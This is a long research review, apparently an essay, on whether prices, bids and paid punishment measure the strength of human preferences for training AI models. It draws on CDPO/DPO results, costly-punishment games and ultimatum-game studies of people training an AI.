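CDPO matched or beat DPO at every setting, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that the result is robust. But its lead in price-weighted accuracy ranged from 4 to 28 points. With β at 0.25, both methods did much worse than guessing, which neither theory nor ordinary label noise would explain. The table supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

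On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often than DPO, but the difference was only 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost more than 90% of the time. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two scored within half a point of each other. Whitfill and Slocum had expected similar scores on these tests, since training on preferences rarely teaches a model new facts.

Correlating the sizes of the model's reward gaps with the held-out prices would test more directly whether CDPO learns preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues did something similar with true values in their simulations.

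### Would free grades work as well?

CDPO differs from DPO in using prices and in replacing the logistic loss with squared error. In the experiment with three prompts, the prices must explain CDPO's advantage, because squared error with the same price on every pair would just count labels, as DPO does. In the other two experiments, squared error may have helped by itself, and training CDPO on shuffled prices would show how much. Kaufmann and colleagues ran this kind of check on simulated data by shuffling the response times, and found that ResponseRank's improvement depended on the real times.

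Comparing prices with grades would show whether annotators need to think about money at all. Suppose a developer counts "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1. In the example with one $5 pair and two 10-cent pairs, the right model wins by 3 to 2 on grades, and it also wins on prices. With four 10-cent pairs, the wrong model wins by 4 to 3 on grades, but it would need more than 50 such pairs to win on prices. Grades should therefore work less well than prices when a few improvements matter far more than the rest, provided that annotators can price those improvements sensibly.

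CardinalPrefs may already contain part of the answer. The judgments made relative to a reference improvement are numerical grades that don't involve money. If the dataset records which method produced each judgment, a researcher could train one model on each kind of judgment and compare the models.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected free ratings and stated prices from the same 530 people, who came from 52 countries and talked to four chatbots based on Meta's Llama models. The researchers had trained one on many people's preferences and another on those preferences plus a learned profile of each participant. A third had details about the participant in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model. After each round of conversations, participants rated the chatbots from 0 to 100. They also bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each one under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak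 rules, and learned only afterwards that no subscriptions were available.

| Chatbot, compared with the ordinary model | Rating | Weekly bid | Cents per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on many people's preferences and a personal profile | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 7.4 |
| Trained on many people's preferences | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 7.6 |
| Personal details in the prompt | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 6.1 |

The ratings and bids ranked the chatbots in the same order, showed similar relative differences between them, and were about equally precise. On an individual conversation topic, participants gave their highest rating and highest bid to the same chatbot 72.3% of the time. The bids therefore added little information about average preferences beyond the ratings, which participants gave on a free slider.

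That result may not extend to dangerous errors. The chatbots differed only modestly, and a slider that stops at 100 leaves little room to record one difference as 500 times as large as another. The $10 limit on bids had the same drawback. Participants also gave their ratings just before bidding and may have wanted their bids to match their ratings.

After accounting for the choice of chatbot, the topic and technical errors, stable differences between people explained 62% of the remaining variation in bids, but only 23% in ratings. Some people bid high for everything, and 18.2% of all bids were zero. Participants who correctly answered a quiz question about what a winning bidder would pay tended to bid less, but adjusting for this didn't change the estimated differences between chatbots. These differences between people are another reason to be wary of comparing one person's price with another's.

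This may explain why Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, found no clear link between ratings and prices. He had 117 people rate the writing of four anonymous chatbots and bid once, between $0 and $15, for access to the one they chose. The average bid was $6.70, with a standard deviation of $4.21. Each additional point for a chatbot's style, on a seven-point scale, went with a bid 52 cents higher, but the margin of error was about $1.30 either way. With one bid per person, Karim could only compare different people, whose bids would have varied widely even if they had liked the writing equally. The bids were also hypothetical, since the study never carried out the purchases.

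It would also help to know whether annotators would give the same price twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers on a free five-point scale, and some of them later judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer both times in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, but strong free grades seem more reliable than weak ones. Whitfill and Slocum could have asked their annotators to price some pairs twice. If an annotator offered $5 for a correction one week and 50 cents the next, squared error would treat both prices as exact.

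### Inferring a trained model's own prices

After training a model on annotators' prices, a developer could test whether it has learned their trade-offs by having it choose between options with several features. The developer would then calculate the trade-offs its choices imply, as market researchers do with people. Accuracy on pairs is a less direct test.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' willingness to pay (WTP) for features of hotel rooms. They told a language model that it was making decisions for a user and gave it 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and six other features. They then fitted a logistic model to the choices and divided each feature's weight by the weight of a dollar to get the implied WTP. The table compares the results for three language models with the values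 that Masiero and others (2015) estimated for hotel guests.

| Feature | Human guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | HK$771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Each floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Hotel club access | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

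The guests valued the view nearly twice as much as club access, while all three language models valued club access more than three times as much as the view. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a reference point, not the correct answer, because one hotel's guests may not represent all users. For a model trained on CardinalPrefs, the annotators' own prices would be a better benchmark.

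A developer could replace the hotel features with features of chatbot answers, such as a correct dose or a livelier style. The choices wouldn't have to include a price, because the ratios between features matter most here. If annotators valued a correct dose 50 times as much as a livelier style, the developer could check whether a CDPO model's choices implied a ratio closer to 50 than a DPO model's choices did.

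The results of such a test depend heavily on wording. The prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails but said little about the view. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the club, its implied value fell by almost half in all three models. A longer description of the view doubled the view's implied value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Swapping the order of the rooms changed GPT-4o's implied value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365. Gemini's values changed the least when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

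Context had an even larger effect. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's choices implied a willingness to pay of HK$92,562 for club access, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so no trade-off could be calculated. Several smaller models gave unusable results, in some cases because they picked whichever room came first.

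The format of the question can also matter. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single set of dollar values could explain six language models' answers to different types of question about the same items. It found persistent disagreement between the question types in all three domains. A developer who used only one type might therefore conclude that a model had learned the annotators' trade-offs when another type would have suggested that it hadn't.

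Consistent choices may not predict what a model does in other situations either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and these values predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing. But the paper reports a gap between these measured preferences and the models' behavior. A model could choose the correct dose over the livelier style whenever a developer offers it that choice, and still write lively answers with the wrong dose.

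## What do people reveal when they pay to punish?

People who pay to punish someone usually object to what that person did, but the amount they spend is a poor measure of how strongly they object. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's. A developer could similarly charge users to reject an AI output, hoping that only those with strong objections would pay. Economists have studied costly punishment mostly in games that students play for real money.

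### The public goods game

Most of this research uses the public goods game, in which the choice that earns each player the most is bad for the group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. Contributing a token therefore costs the player 0.6 tokens but makes the group as a whole 0.6 tokens richer. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute theirs, this "free rider" ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

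Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage to each round. Players saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10% of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Nobody found out who had punished them.

If players cared only about their own earnings, and knew this about each other, they would neither punish nor contribute. The 112 students in the experiment behaved very differently. Each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, either in the same group throughout or in groups that the researchers reshuffled every round.

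| Groups | Average contribution in the last round, without punishment | Average contribution in the last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 1.9 of 20 | 12.3 of 20 |
| Same four players throughout | 3.2 of 20 | 18.2 of 20 |

Players punished free riders more heavily the further they fell below the average contribution of the others. Each token of shortfall added about 0.24 punishment points in the reshuffled groups and 0.42 in the fixed ones. In a fixed group, a player might punish a free rider to get larger contributions from them later. But players also punished in a version of the game where no two people met twice, so many of them must have had another reason.

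People may pay to punish because they are angry. Fehr and Gächter asked other people to imagine meeting a free rider who had contributed 2, and to rate their anger from 1 to 7. The average was 5.7 if the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18, and 3.8 if they had contributed between 3 and 7. These ratings, which cost nothing to give, increased with the size of the offense, as punishment did. People give up money for similar reasons in the ultimatum game, where they can reject an unfair offer so that neither side gets anything.

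The punishment points are hard to turn into a measure of strength of preference because the price of removing another player's tokens kept changing. A player's first point against someone with 44 tokens cost 1 token and removed 4.4, while the tenth cost 5 tokens and removed the same amount. Researchers had to set the price themselves to measure how people respond to it.

### What happens when the price changes?

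In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman studied paid punishment with 216 people, who played five rounds in groups of three and were never grouped with the same person twice. Each player started a round with 10 experimental dollars, worth 25 real cents each, and every dollar contributed to the group paid each member 60 cents. Players could then pay to reduce the other two members' earnings. The price of removing one dollar changed at random from round to round. One set of players faced prices between zero and $1.20, another between zero and 30 cents, and a third between 30 and 70 cents.

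The table shows how much punishment players bought, on average, for each person they could have punished. Multiplying that average by the price gives the average amount they spent per person. All amounts are in experimental money.

| Price of removing $1 | Average amount removed per target | Average spending per target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | More than $3 | Nothing |
| 5 cents | $1.95 | 10 cents |
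| 10 cents | $1.62 | 16 cents |
| 60 cents | $0.49 | 29 cents |
| $1.20 | $0.38 | 46 cents |

People bought less punishment when it was more expensive, as they do with most goods. But the price rose 24-fold between 5 cents and $1.20, while the amount they bought fell only to about a fifth, so their spending rose almost fivefold. A random draw decided who faced which price, so people at each price should have objected about equally strongly on average. A developer who looked only at spending would instead conclude that people facing the highest price objected almost five times as strongly as those who paid 5 cents, and that those who could punish for free didn't object at all.

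The amount of punishment is just as misleading without the price, because equal punishments can follow offenses of very different sizes. In Anderson and Putterman's statistical model, a player who can remove a dollar for 10 cents takes, on average, 50 cents from someone who contributed $2.70 less than the others. When removing a dollar costs 60 cents, the average player takes the same 50 cents from someone who contributed $5.20 less.

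At a fixed price, though, people do punish larger offenses more. When removing a dollar costs 30 cents, the model predicts a punishment of 43 cents for a shortfall of $2 and 73 cents for a shortfall of $4. A developer who charged people to object could therefore compare objections to two outputs by charging the same price for both, or by setting prices at random and estimating how much people would buy at each price.

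Spending on punishment does not always rise with its price. In *The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006), 72 students played 15 rounds in which each could see and punish only one other player. Removing one token from that player cost between a quarter of a token and 4 tokens. A 1% rise in the price cut the amount of punishment by 1.22%, or by 0.79% after Carpenter adjusted for other influences, such as how little the target and the punisher had contributed. Total spending falls only if a 1% price rise cuts the amount by more than 1%, so the first estimate implies that people spend less as the price rises, while the second implies that they spend more.

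Without those adjustments, the students in Carpenter's experiment spent less as the price rose. Those who faced rising prices had stopped punishing altogether by the time it cost 4 tokens to remove one. Together, the two experiments suggest that spending rises with the price while punishment is cheap and falls once it becomes expensive. People facing a very low price could therefore spend the same amount as people facing a very high one.

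Carpenter also found that players punished slightly less when they had more money. A 1% rise in earnings went with a 0.27% fall in punishment, but high earners were often free riders, who had less reason to punish. After he adjusted for this, the fall was only 0.09% and no longer statistically significant. The differences in earnings were small and temporary, so the result is not good evidence about how rich and poor people would use paid feedback.

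### Spending less because punishment works

People may also spend little on punishment because it has already worked. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied how much damage a token of punishment did. Each version of the experiment had 24 players in fixed groups of four, and each player started every round with 20 tokens. The table shows players' average contributions and earnings per round, and total punishment over ten rounds.

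| Tokens removed for each token spent | Average contribution | Total spent on punishment | Total removed from targets | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment possible | 4.7 | – | – | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 300 | 300 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 256 | 512 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 202 | 606 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 102 | 408 | 28.1 |

When each token did four times as much damage, players spent about a third as much on punishment. They may have disliked free riding just as much, but there was much less of it to punish. If people paid to object to an AI model's answers and the developer retrained the model in response, spending would probably fall in the same way. Low spending in a later month could mean the model had improved, people had stopped caring, or they had given up on the system. The developer could tell these apart by occasionally showing people the same answer from the old model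 and checking whether they would still pay to reject it.

### Litter on a railway platform

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people what they risk by objecting to an offense, and the risk may rise with the seriousness of the offense. For *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) sent actors to drop litter in front of passengers at two train stations in Cologne. Some dropped an empty coffee cup, and others dropped a large paper bag of litter that included the same cup.

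Passengers rebuked the actor in 14.9% of cases for the cup and 14.4% for the bag, with about equal severity. With 404 trials, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as those in laboratory games. Yet other passengers surveyed at the same stations said that the bag would bother them more and that the person who dropped it deserved a stronger reprimand.

The surveys suggest why people did not act on that difference. Among passengers who would be bothered but would not intervene, 53.7% gave fear of retaliation as a reason for the cup and 67% for the bag. People may have assumed that someone who drops a whole bag of litter is more likely to retaliate against a stranger who complains. If so, the greater perceived risk may have cancelled out the stronger objection.

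In half the trials, the actor also dropped some books a few seconds later, so passengers could punish her more safely by not helping her pick them up. They helped 13.0% of the time after she littered with the cup and 11.8% after the bag. In an earlier experiment at the same place, 42.9% had helped someone who hadn't littered. So passengers punished litterers by withholding help, but again not in proportion to the offense, and fear is unlikely to explain the lack of proportion. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that, for people willing to withhold help, littering with a coffee cup was reason enough. In their second survey, 90.3% of those who would refuse to help at least one of the two litterers would refuse to help both.

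If people can only choose whether or not to punish, someone who already punishes a minor offense can't respond more strongly to a major one. In Cologne, free survey answers differed between the two offenses, but neither form of punishment did. Reports about an AI system could also fail to separate serious failures from trivial ones if the serious ones took more effort or courage to report. For example, someone who reports a dangerous answer about a medical condition may have to reveal that they have it.

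### A few people do much of the punishing

Averages hide large differences between people. Anderson and Putterman's statistical analysis sorted their players into three groups.

| Share of players | How often they punished | Average amount removed per target | What they responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 4% of opportunities | $0.24 | Almost never punished unless it was free or nearly free |
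| 47% | 32% | $1.19 | Price and the target's free riding |
| 22% | 67% | $2.00 | Price, but free riding only when punishment was free |

The last group made up less than a quarter of the players but did about 41% of the punishing. When they had to pay, they punished high contributors about as heavily as low contributors. A system that gave people influence in proportion to what they bought would therefore have given the most influence to the punishers who distinguished least between the two.

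Some of the players who almost never punished may have objected strongly to free riding. Many players said afterwards that punishment was wrong, or that it was irrational because it cost them money and couldn't benefit them. Treating their refusal to pay as indifference would be a mistake, like recording a protest answer as a price of zero.

Galak and Chow (2019), in *Compensate a little, but punish a lot*, found an even sharper split. Their participants watched someone keep all of $20 in each of five rounds instead of sharing it, then receive a random $25 bonus. Participants could spend up to $50 of their own earnings to punish this person, who was actually a computer program. Each dollar they spent removed $4. Only 35.8% spent anything, but those who did spent $21.21 on average. The average across all participants was $7.59, which is typical of neither group. Similarly, if an AI company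 knew only that its users would pay an average of $1 to remove an answer, it could not tell whether all of them objected mildly or one in 50 would pay $50 and the rest nothing.

Galak and Chow argue that people see a punishment as adequate only if it takes away everything the offender gained unfairly. When they lowered the rate so that each dollar spent removed only one dollar, the share of people who punished fell to 16.1% and average spending fell to $1.54. If they are right, the amount people spend depends partly on how much the target has. At the original rate, about $31 was enough to take all of the selfish player's $125, and more than a quarter of the punishers spent at least that much. A furious person had no reason to spend more than someone just annoyed enough to want the full punishment.

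### Does a price filter out noise?

Anderson and Putterman's results give only limited support to the idea that people punish carelessly or at random when it is free, and that even a small price might stop them. Players punished in 56% of cases when it was free and 27% when they had to pay, so the price discouraged many of them. But free punishment was far from random. According to a separate estimate for a price of zero, players removed $3.26 from someone with a shortfall of $2 and $4.58 from someone with a shortfall of $4.

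People punished somewhat more selectively when they had to pay. Doubling the shortfall in someone's contribution from $2 to $4 increased punishment by about 40% when it was free and by about 70% when its price was 30 cents. People whose contributions matched the average received about 78 cents more punishment when it was free. This extra punishment may have been careless, or it may have reflected real but mild objections that weren't worth paying for.

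Charging for punishment did much less to protect the most generous players. About 24% of free punishments and 23% of paid ones hit someone who had contributed the most in the group or tied for the most. These counts include ties, so some targets had contributed no more than anyone else. Still, if people had punished generous players mainly out of carelessness, charging for punishment should have reduced the share that hit them.

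Carpenter's experiment shows that the effect of price depends on who is punishing. When the price rose by 1%, players who contributed a lot cut their punishment of free riders by only 0.34%, while free riders cut their punishment of other free riders by 1.03%. Raising the price therefore gave relatively more weight to people who followed the standard they enforced. But four free riders who punished contributors hardly responded to the price. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their behavior suggests that people with a strong motive will pay to punish, whatever the motive is.

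### Forty rounds of free disapproval

A developer could also let people express disapproval without charging them or harming anyone. Several short experiments had found that free disapproval makes people more cooperative. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, tested whether this lasts. They had 224 Canadian students play 40 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, under one of four conditions:

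- Players could pay to reduce each other's earnings.
- They could send each other up to ten disapproval points for free.
- They could give the same ratings in private, so that nobody else saw them.
- They could do none of these things.

In the first seven rounds, groups with costly punishment contributed about 5 tokens more, out of a possible 80, than groups with public disapproval, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the last seven rounds, the gap was about 33 tokens, and the groups with public disapproval contributed about as much as those with no feedback. Sparks and colleagues conclude that people learn to ignore disapproval that has no consequences.

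This evidence concerns whether disapproval changes the recipient's behavior, not whether it accurately reflects the sender's opinion. Free disapproval did reflect opinion fairly well. Players aimed most of it at low contributors and sent more over time as contributions fell. Costly punishment did not increase in the same way, and many groups used little or none in the later rounds. The experiment did not test which of the two measured objections more accurately. The amounts are not comparable either, because a disapproval point had no effect on earnings, while a punishment point cost the sender money and removed 10% of the target's earnings.

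Private ratings are the closest equivalent to an annotator's free grade, because they can't influence the person being rated. Out of a possible 120 disapproval points per round, groups sent about 15 more when the ratings were public. People may exaggerate when they have an audience, but the difference was only marginally significant, and groups with private ratings also contributed more, so they had less to disapprove of. Their high contributions were probably a fluke, since only the first seven groups tested showed them.

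Free disapproval failed to sustain cooperation, but that is a weak argument against free labels in reward learning. The players could ignore disapproval that did not affect their earnings. When a language model is trained, the developer decides how much each label changes it, whether or not anyone paid to give the label.

### Punishing the generous

Some players punish those who contribute the most, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied it in 2008, and *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with groups of 12 designed to find out who does it and to whom. In experiments in Southern Europe, *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* found so much of it in the standard public goods game that allowing punishment raised contributions only slightly. In a second game, where the benefit was not proportional to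 the total contributed, antisocial punishment was rare and players contributed 95% of what they had. How often people punish high contributors therefore depends on the rules of the game as well as on who is playing.

Fehr and Gächter asked their players about their decisions afterwards and drew up five possible reasons for punishing people who contributed more than average:

- **Mistakes.** Players could take money away but not give it, so every slip counted as punishment.
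- **High standards.** Someone who contributed almost everything might think that even an above-average contribution was too low.
- **Relative earnings.** Some players wanted to earn more than the others.
- **Expected punishment.** Free riders who expected generous players to punish them might strike first.
- **Revenge.** Players who had been targets in the previous round might blame the generous players for it.

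Only a player with high standards objects to the size of the contribution. The others would pay for reasons a developer would not want to treat as a judgment of quality. The first reason also points to a flaw that a feedback system could easily share. If users can pay to reject an answer but not to support it, their mistakes will all count against answers and won't cancel out.

A high price should discourage people who punish to get ahead. If removing a dollar from the target costs 30 cents, the punisher gains 70 cents relative to the target. At a price of one dollar there is no relative gain, and Galak and Chow cite earlier research in which spiteful punishment disappeared at that rate. At Anderson and Putterman's higher price of $1.20, players still punished in 23 of 144 cases. In 17 of those, the target had contributed no more than the punisher, so paying left the punisher behind the target,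 or further behind. These players were trying neither to get ahead nor to make earnings more equal, so a real objection is a more likely explanation. But people bought only about an eighth as much punishment at $1.20 as when it was free, so a price high enough to rule out getting ahead as a motive also suppressed most of the objections.

### Punishing for reputation or profit

People may also punish to impress others. Jordan and others argued in 2016 that punishing someone who has wronged a third person can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. Signaling can't explain the results of Fehr and Gächter or Anderson and Putterman, because no player learned who had punished whom. But if a developer collecting paid feedback published the names of people who paid to object to an offensive answer, someone with a mild objection might pay to make a good impression. Keeping payments private would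 remove that incentive, though it would also remove any social pressure on people to justify what they paid for.

Profit is a more direct threat. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player received $20 and could either keep it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 away from the first, and in some rounds earned a 5-cent bonus for doing so.

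| Behavior of the first player | Punished without a bonus | Punished with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the money | 51% | 72% |
| Split it equally | 8% | 23% |

The bonus increased both kinds of punishment but made each punishment less informative. If half of the first players kept the money, 86% of punishments would fall on selfish players without the bonus and 76% with it. The first players also shared less often when they knew that the punisher could earn a bonus, even before anyone had punished them. Alam and Rai suggest that this happened because people could no longer tell whether a punishment came from disapproval or a desire for money. In a later experiment, they announced that punishers could punish only players who kept everything. This made people more willing to share, especially when punishers earned a bonus.

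People with nothing to gain punished selfish players more than six times as often as fair ones. In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, the most generous players received about the same share of free punishment as of punishment that people paid for. So charging people to object may matter less than preventing them from profiting by it. A developer who pays annotators a bonus for every harmful answer they report, without checking the reports, gives them the same incentive as Alam and Rai's 5 cents.

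## Will people pay to change what an AI learns?

People will give up small sums to influence what an AI learns, even if they will never deal with that AI. The main experiments come from one research group and use one game. In the group's 2023 experiments, rejecting an unfair offer cost people less than a cent on average. It is also unclear whether people paid for a fairer AI or just behaved differently because they knew an AI was learning from them.

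### Turning down an unfair split

The experiments use the ultimatum game, in which two people divide a sum of money, such as $10. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts it, each gets the suggested share, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. A prominent explanation is anger, which is also used to explain why people punish free riders.

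A responder who rejects an offer gives up that money to punish the proposer. In a $10 split, rejecting $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, so the responder pays 11 cents for each dollar the proposer loses. Rejecting $3 raises that to 43 cents. People reject low offers more often, but low offers are also the cheapest to punish, so rejection rates alone don't show how quickly anger fades as offers improve.

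Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people play differently when they are training an AI. In their first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds online as responders, half against an AI proposer and half against a human one. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They told the other 103 nothing about training.

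The trainers rejected more unfair offers than the other players did, but about as many fair ones. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a lot. Players rejected the AI's offers about as often as a person's. Most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI than from a person. The researchers suggest their result differed because their anonymous online format made the human proposers seem less real.

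### A sacrifice of about five cents

Players stood to lose much less than the dollar amounts on the screen, because the researchers paid out only one of the 24 rounds, chosen at random, at 5% of its value. A $3 offer was worth 15 cents if its round was chosen, or 15 / 24 = 0.6 cents on average. If all six amounts appeared equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average, which is about 20 seconds' pay at the study's base rate of $8.50 an hour.

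We can use these amounts to bound what teaching the AI was worth to a player. Each dollar on the screen was worth about 0.2 cents on average. For example, a player might normally reject only $1 offers but reject everything up to $3 when training an AI.

- She normally accepts $2, so the satisfaction of rejecting a $2 offer is worth at most 0.4 cents to her. Rejecting a fairer offer should be no more satisfying.
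- She rejects $3 when training, so that satisfaction and the value of teaching the AI must together be worth at least 0.6 cents. The teaching is therefore worth at least 0.2 cents.
- She accepts $4 when training, so the teaching is worth at most 0.8 cents.

But players may not have done this arithmetic. The screen showed offers such as "I get $6 and you get $4", and someone who took those dollars at face value was weighing amounts 480 times as large. The same choices would then mean that players valued teaching at between $1 and $4. We can't tell from the experiment which amounts players had in mind, so it gives little idea of how much they cared.

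Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been willing to train the AI only because little money was at stake. They cite evidence that responders accept unfair offers more often when the sums are larger, and suggest raising the stakes to find the amount at which people put their own earnings first.

### Training an AI for other people

The trainers in the first experiment might have given up money to earn more later. The later session paid 15% of a round's value instead of 5%. If it had the same format, with the trained AI making half of the offers, trainers would have earned back the 5 cents if the AI raised its average offer by only 67 cents.

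The second experiment tested this explanation with 335 people in three groups. One group trained an AI that they would face later, another trained an AI that only other participants would face, and a control group heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also rejected more fair offers, mainly those of $4.

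People who trained the AI for others rejected about as many offers as those who trained it for themselves. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but people clearly didn't need the prospect of facing the AI to behave this way. The researchers note that people may still have hoped for something in return, if they assumed others were training a fair AI for them.

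TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, describes another version in which players learned that nobody in the study would face the AI they trained. The results were again very similar. This counts against the idea that players were paying to get somebody better treatment, though they may have assumed that the AI would be used elsewhere or wanted it to be fair for its own sake.

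### When the training stops

People kept rejecting unfair offers after an AI stopped learning from their choices in Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), which reports five experiments. After playing once, participants could play again, this time knowing that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. If they had rejected offers only to influence the AI, they should have gone back to their usual behavior. The researchers conclude that the behavior had become a habit.

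People can't have given up money in those later rejections to influence the AI, because by then they had no influence over it. They may have done so in the earlier ones, since a habit can begin as a deliberate choice. In WashU's news report on the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the consequences. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

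The persistence also makes it harder for a developer to find out what someone would ordinarily choose, because asking the same person to play again without training would give a distorted answer. The developer would need to observe that person before the training or compare them with people who had never trained an AI.

In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to offers of money rather than make them. Either they or other participants would later make offers to this AI. Participants who would make the later offers themselves could have profited twice by accepting low offers, because they would have received money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers infer that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

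That inference assumes that people who deliberate will try to earn as much as possible. Someone could think carefully, decide that an AI should refuse unfair offers, and accept lower earnings as a result. Asking participants to explain their choices, or to decide under time pressure, would help distinguish an automatic reaction from a considered principle.

People may also need to know what their choices will do. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), some participants could decide whether their choices would train an AI for future players, and whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training, but most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

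This suggests that knowing about the training isn't enough to change behavior. But participants chose whether to read the explanation, and those who did may already have been more attentive or more concerned about fairness. The result also means that a developer could see the same rejection from someone who read the explanation and is trying to teach the AI, or from someone who didn't read it and is just refusing a bad offer.

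### Caring about the AI, or playing differently?

The extra rejections may show how much people care about what the AI does. They may also show that people behave differently when they are training an AI, so the data don't reflect their ordinary preferences. Both can be true of the same choice. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of someone who skips a song they like because they don't want a music service to recommend many more like it. They give up a few minutes of pleasure to influence later recommendations. The skip accurately signals what they want the service to play in future, but wrongly suggests that they dislike the song.

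Which preference matters depends on what the developer wants the AI to do. Suppose an AI proposer tries to keep as much of each $10 as it can. People ordinarily accept $3 offers 85% of the time and $4 offers 95% of the time. Offering $3 earns the AI $7 × 0.85 = $5.95 on average, and offering $4 earns it $6 × 0.95 = $5.70, so it offers $3. If people accept $3 only 70% of the time while training it, a $3 offer seems to earn only $4.90, and the AI learns to offer $4. Trainers who wanted a fairer AI have succeeded, but a developer who wanted to predict what people ordinarily accept would get the wrong answer.

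A player rejects an offer when the satisfaction of rejecting it, plus the value of teaching the AI, exceeds the money given up. Comparing trainers with a control group therefore shows how much people value teaching the AI only if both groups get the same satisfaction from rejecting. They may not have in the 2023 experiments, because only the trainers saw the webcam, which may have made them feel watched and keener to appear fair. Showing the control group the same picture with the words "offer recorded" would test for this.

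Other changes to the experiment would also help to separate the two explanations. The table shows what each predicts.

| Change to the experiment | If people are paying to influence the AI | If training makes them play differently |
|---|---|---|
| Only one choice in ten will reach the AI | They reject fewer unfair offers | They reject about as many |
| Nobody will face the AI | They reject fewer, unless they care about its conduct for its own sake | They reject about as many |
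| The AI no longer learns from them | They return to their usual behavior | They may continue |
| The AI makes lower offers after each rejection | They accept more offers to keep it fair | They still reject unfair offers |

The results from ending the training, and from telling people that nobody would face the AI, fit the right-hand column better. The last change would be the most informative, because people who wanted a fair AI would have to act against their own anger. It would also fill a gap in existing studies. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues told participants that their choices would train an AI but didn't say how. They note that players could have imagined an AI that learned to be fair, to maximize its own earnings or even to minimize the players' earnings.

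These changes would measure the strength of people's preferences only if the researchers also varied the money at stake. They could pay players a random bonus of between 1 cent and $5 for accepting an unfair offer, and compare how quickly rejections fall among trainers and other players as the bonus rises. This would produce a demand curve for influence over the AI, like those economists have estimated for punishment.

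### Rewards as messages

Someone training a learner may choose a reward or punishment based on what it will teach. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) describe how a teacher can use rewards either as incentives, which the learner will try to collect, or as messages about which actions are correct.

The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog's owner wants it to walk along a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If the dog takes the biscuits as messages, it learns the route. If it just wants as many biscuits as possible, it walks back and forth along the path and never goes inside. Researchers call this kind of loop a "positive reward cycle".

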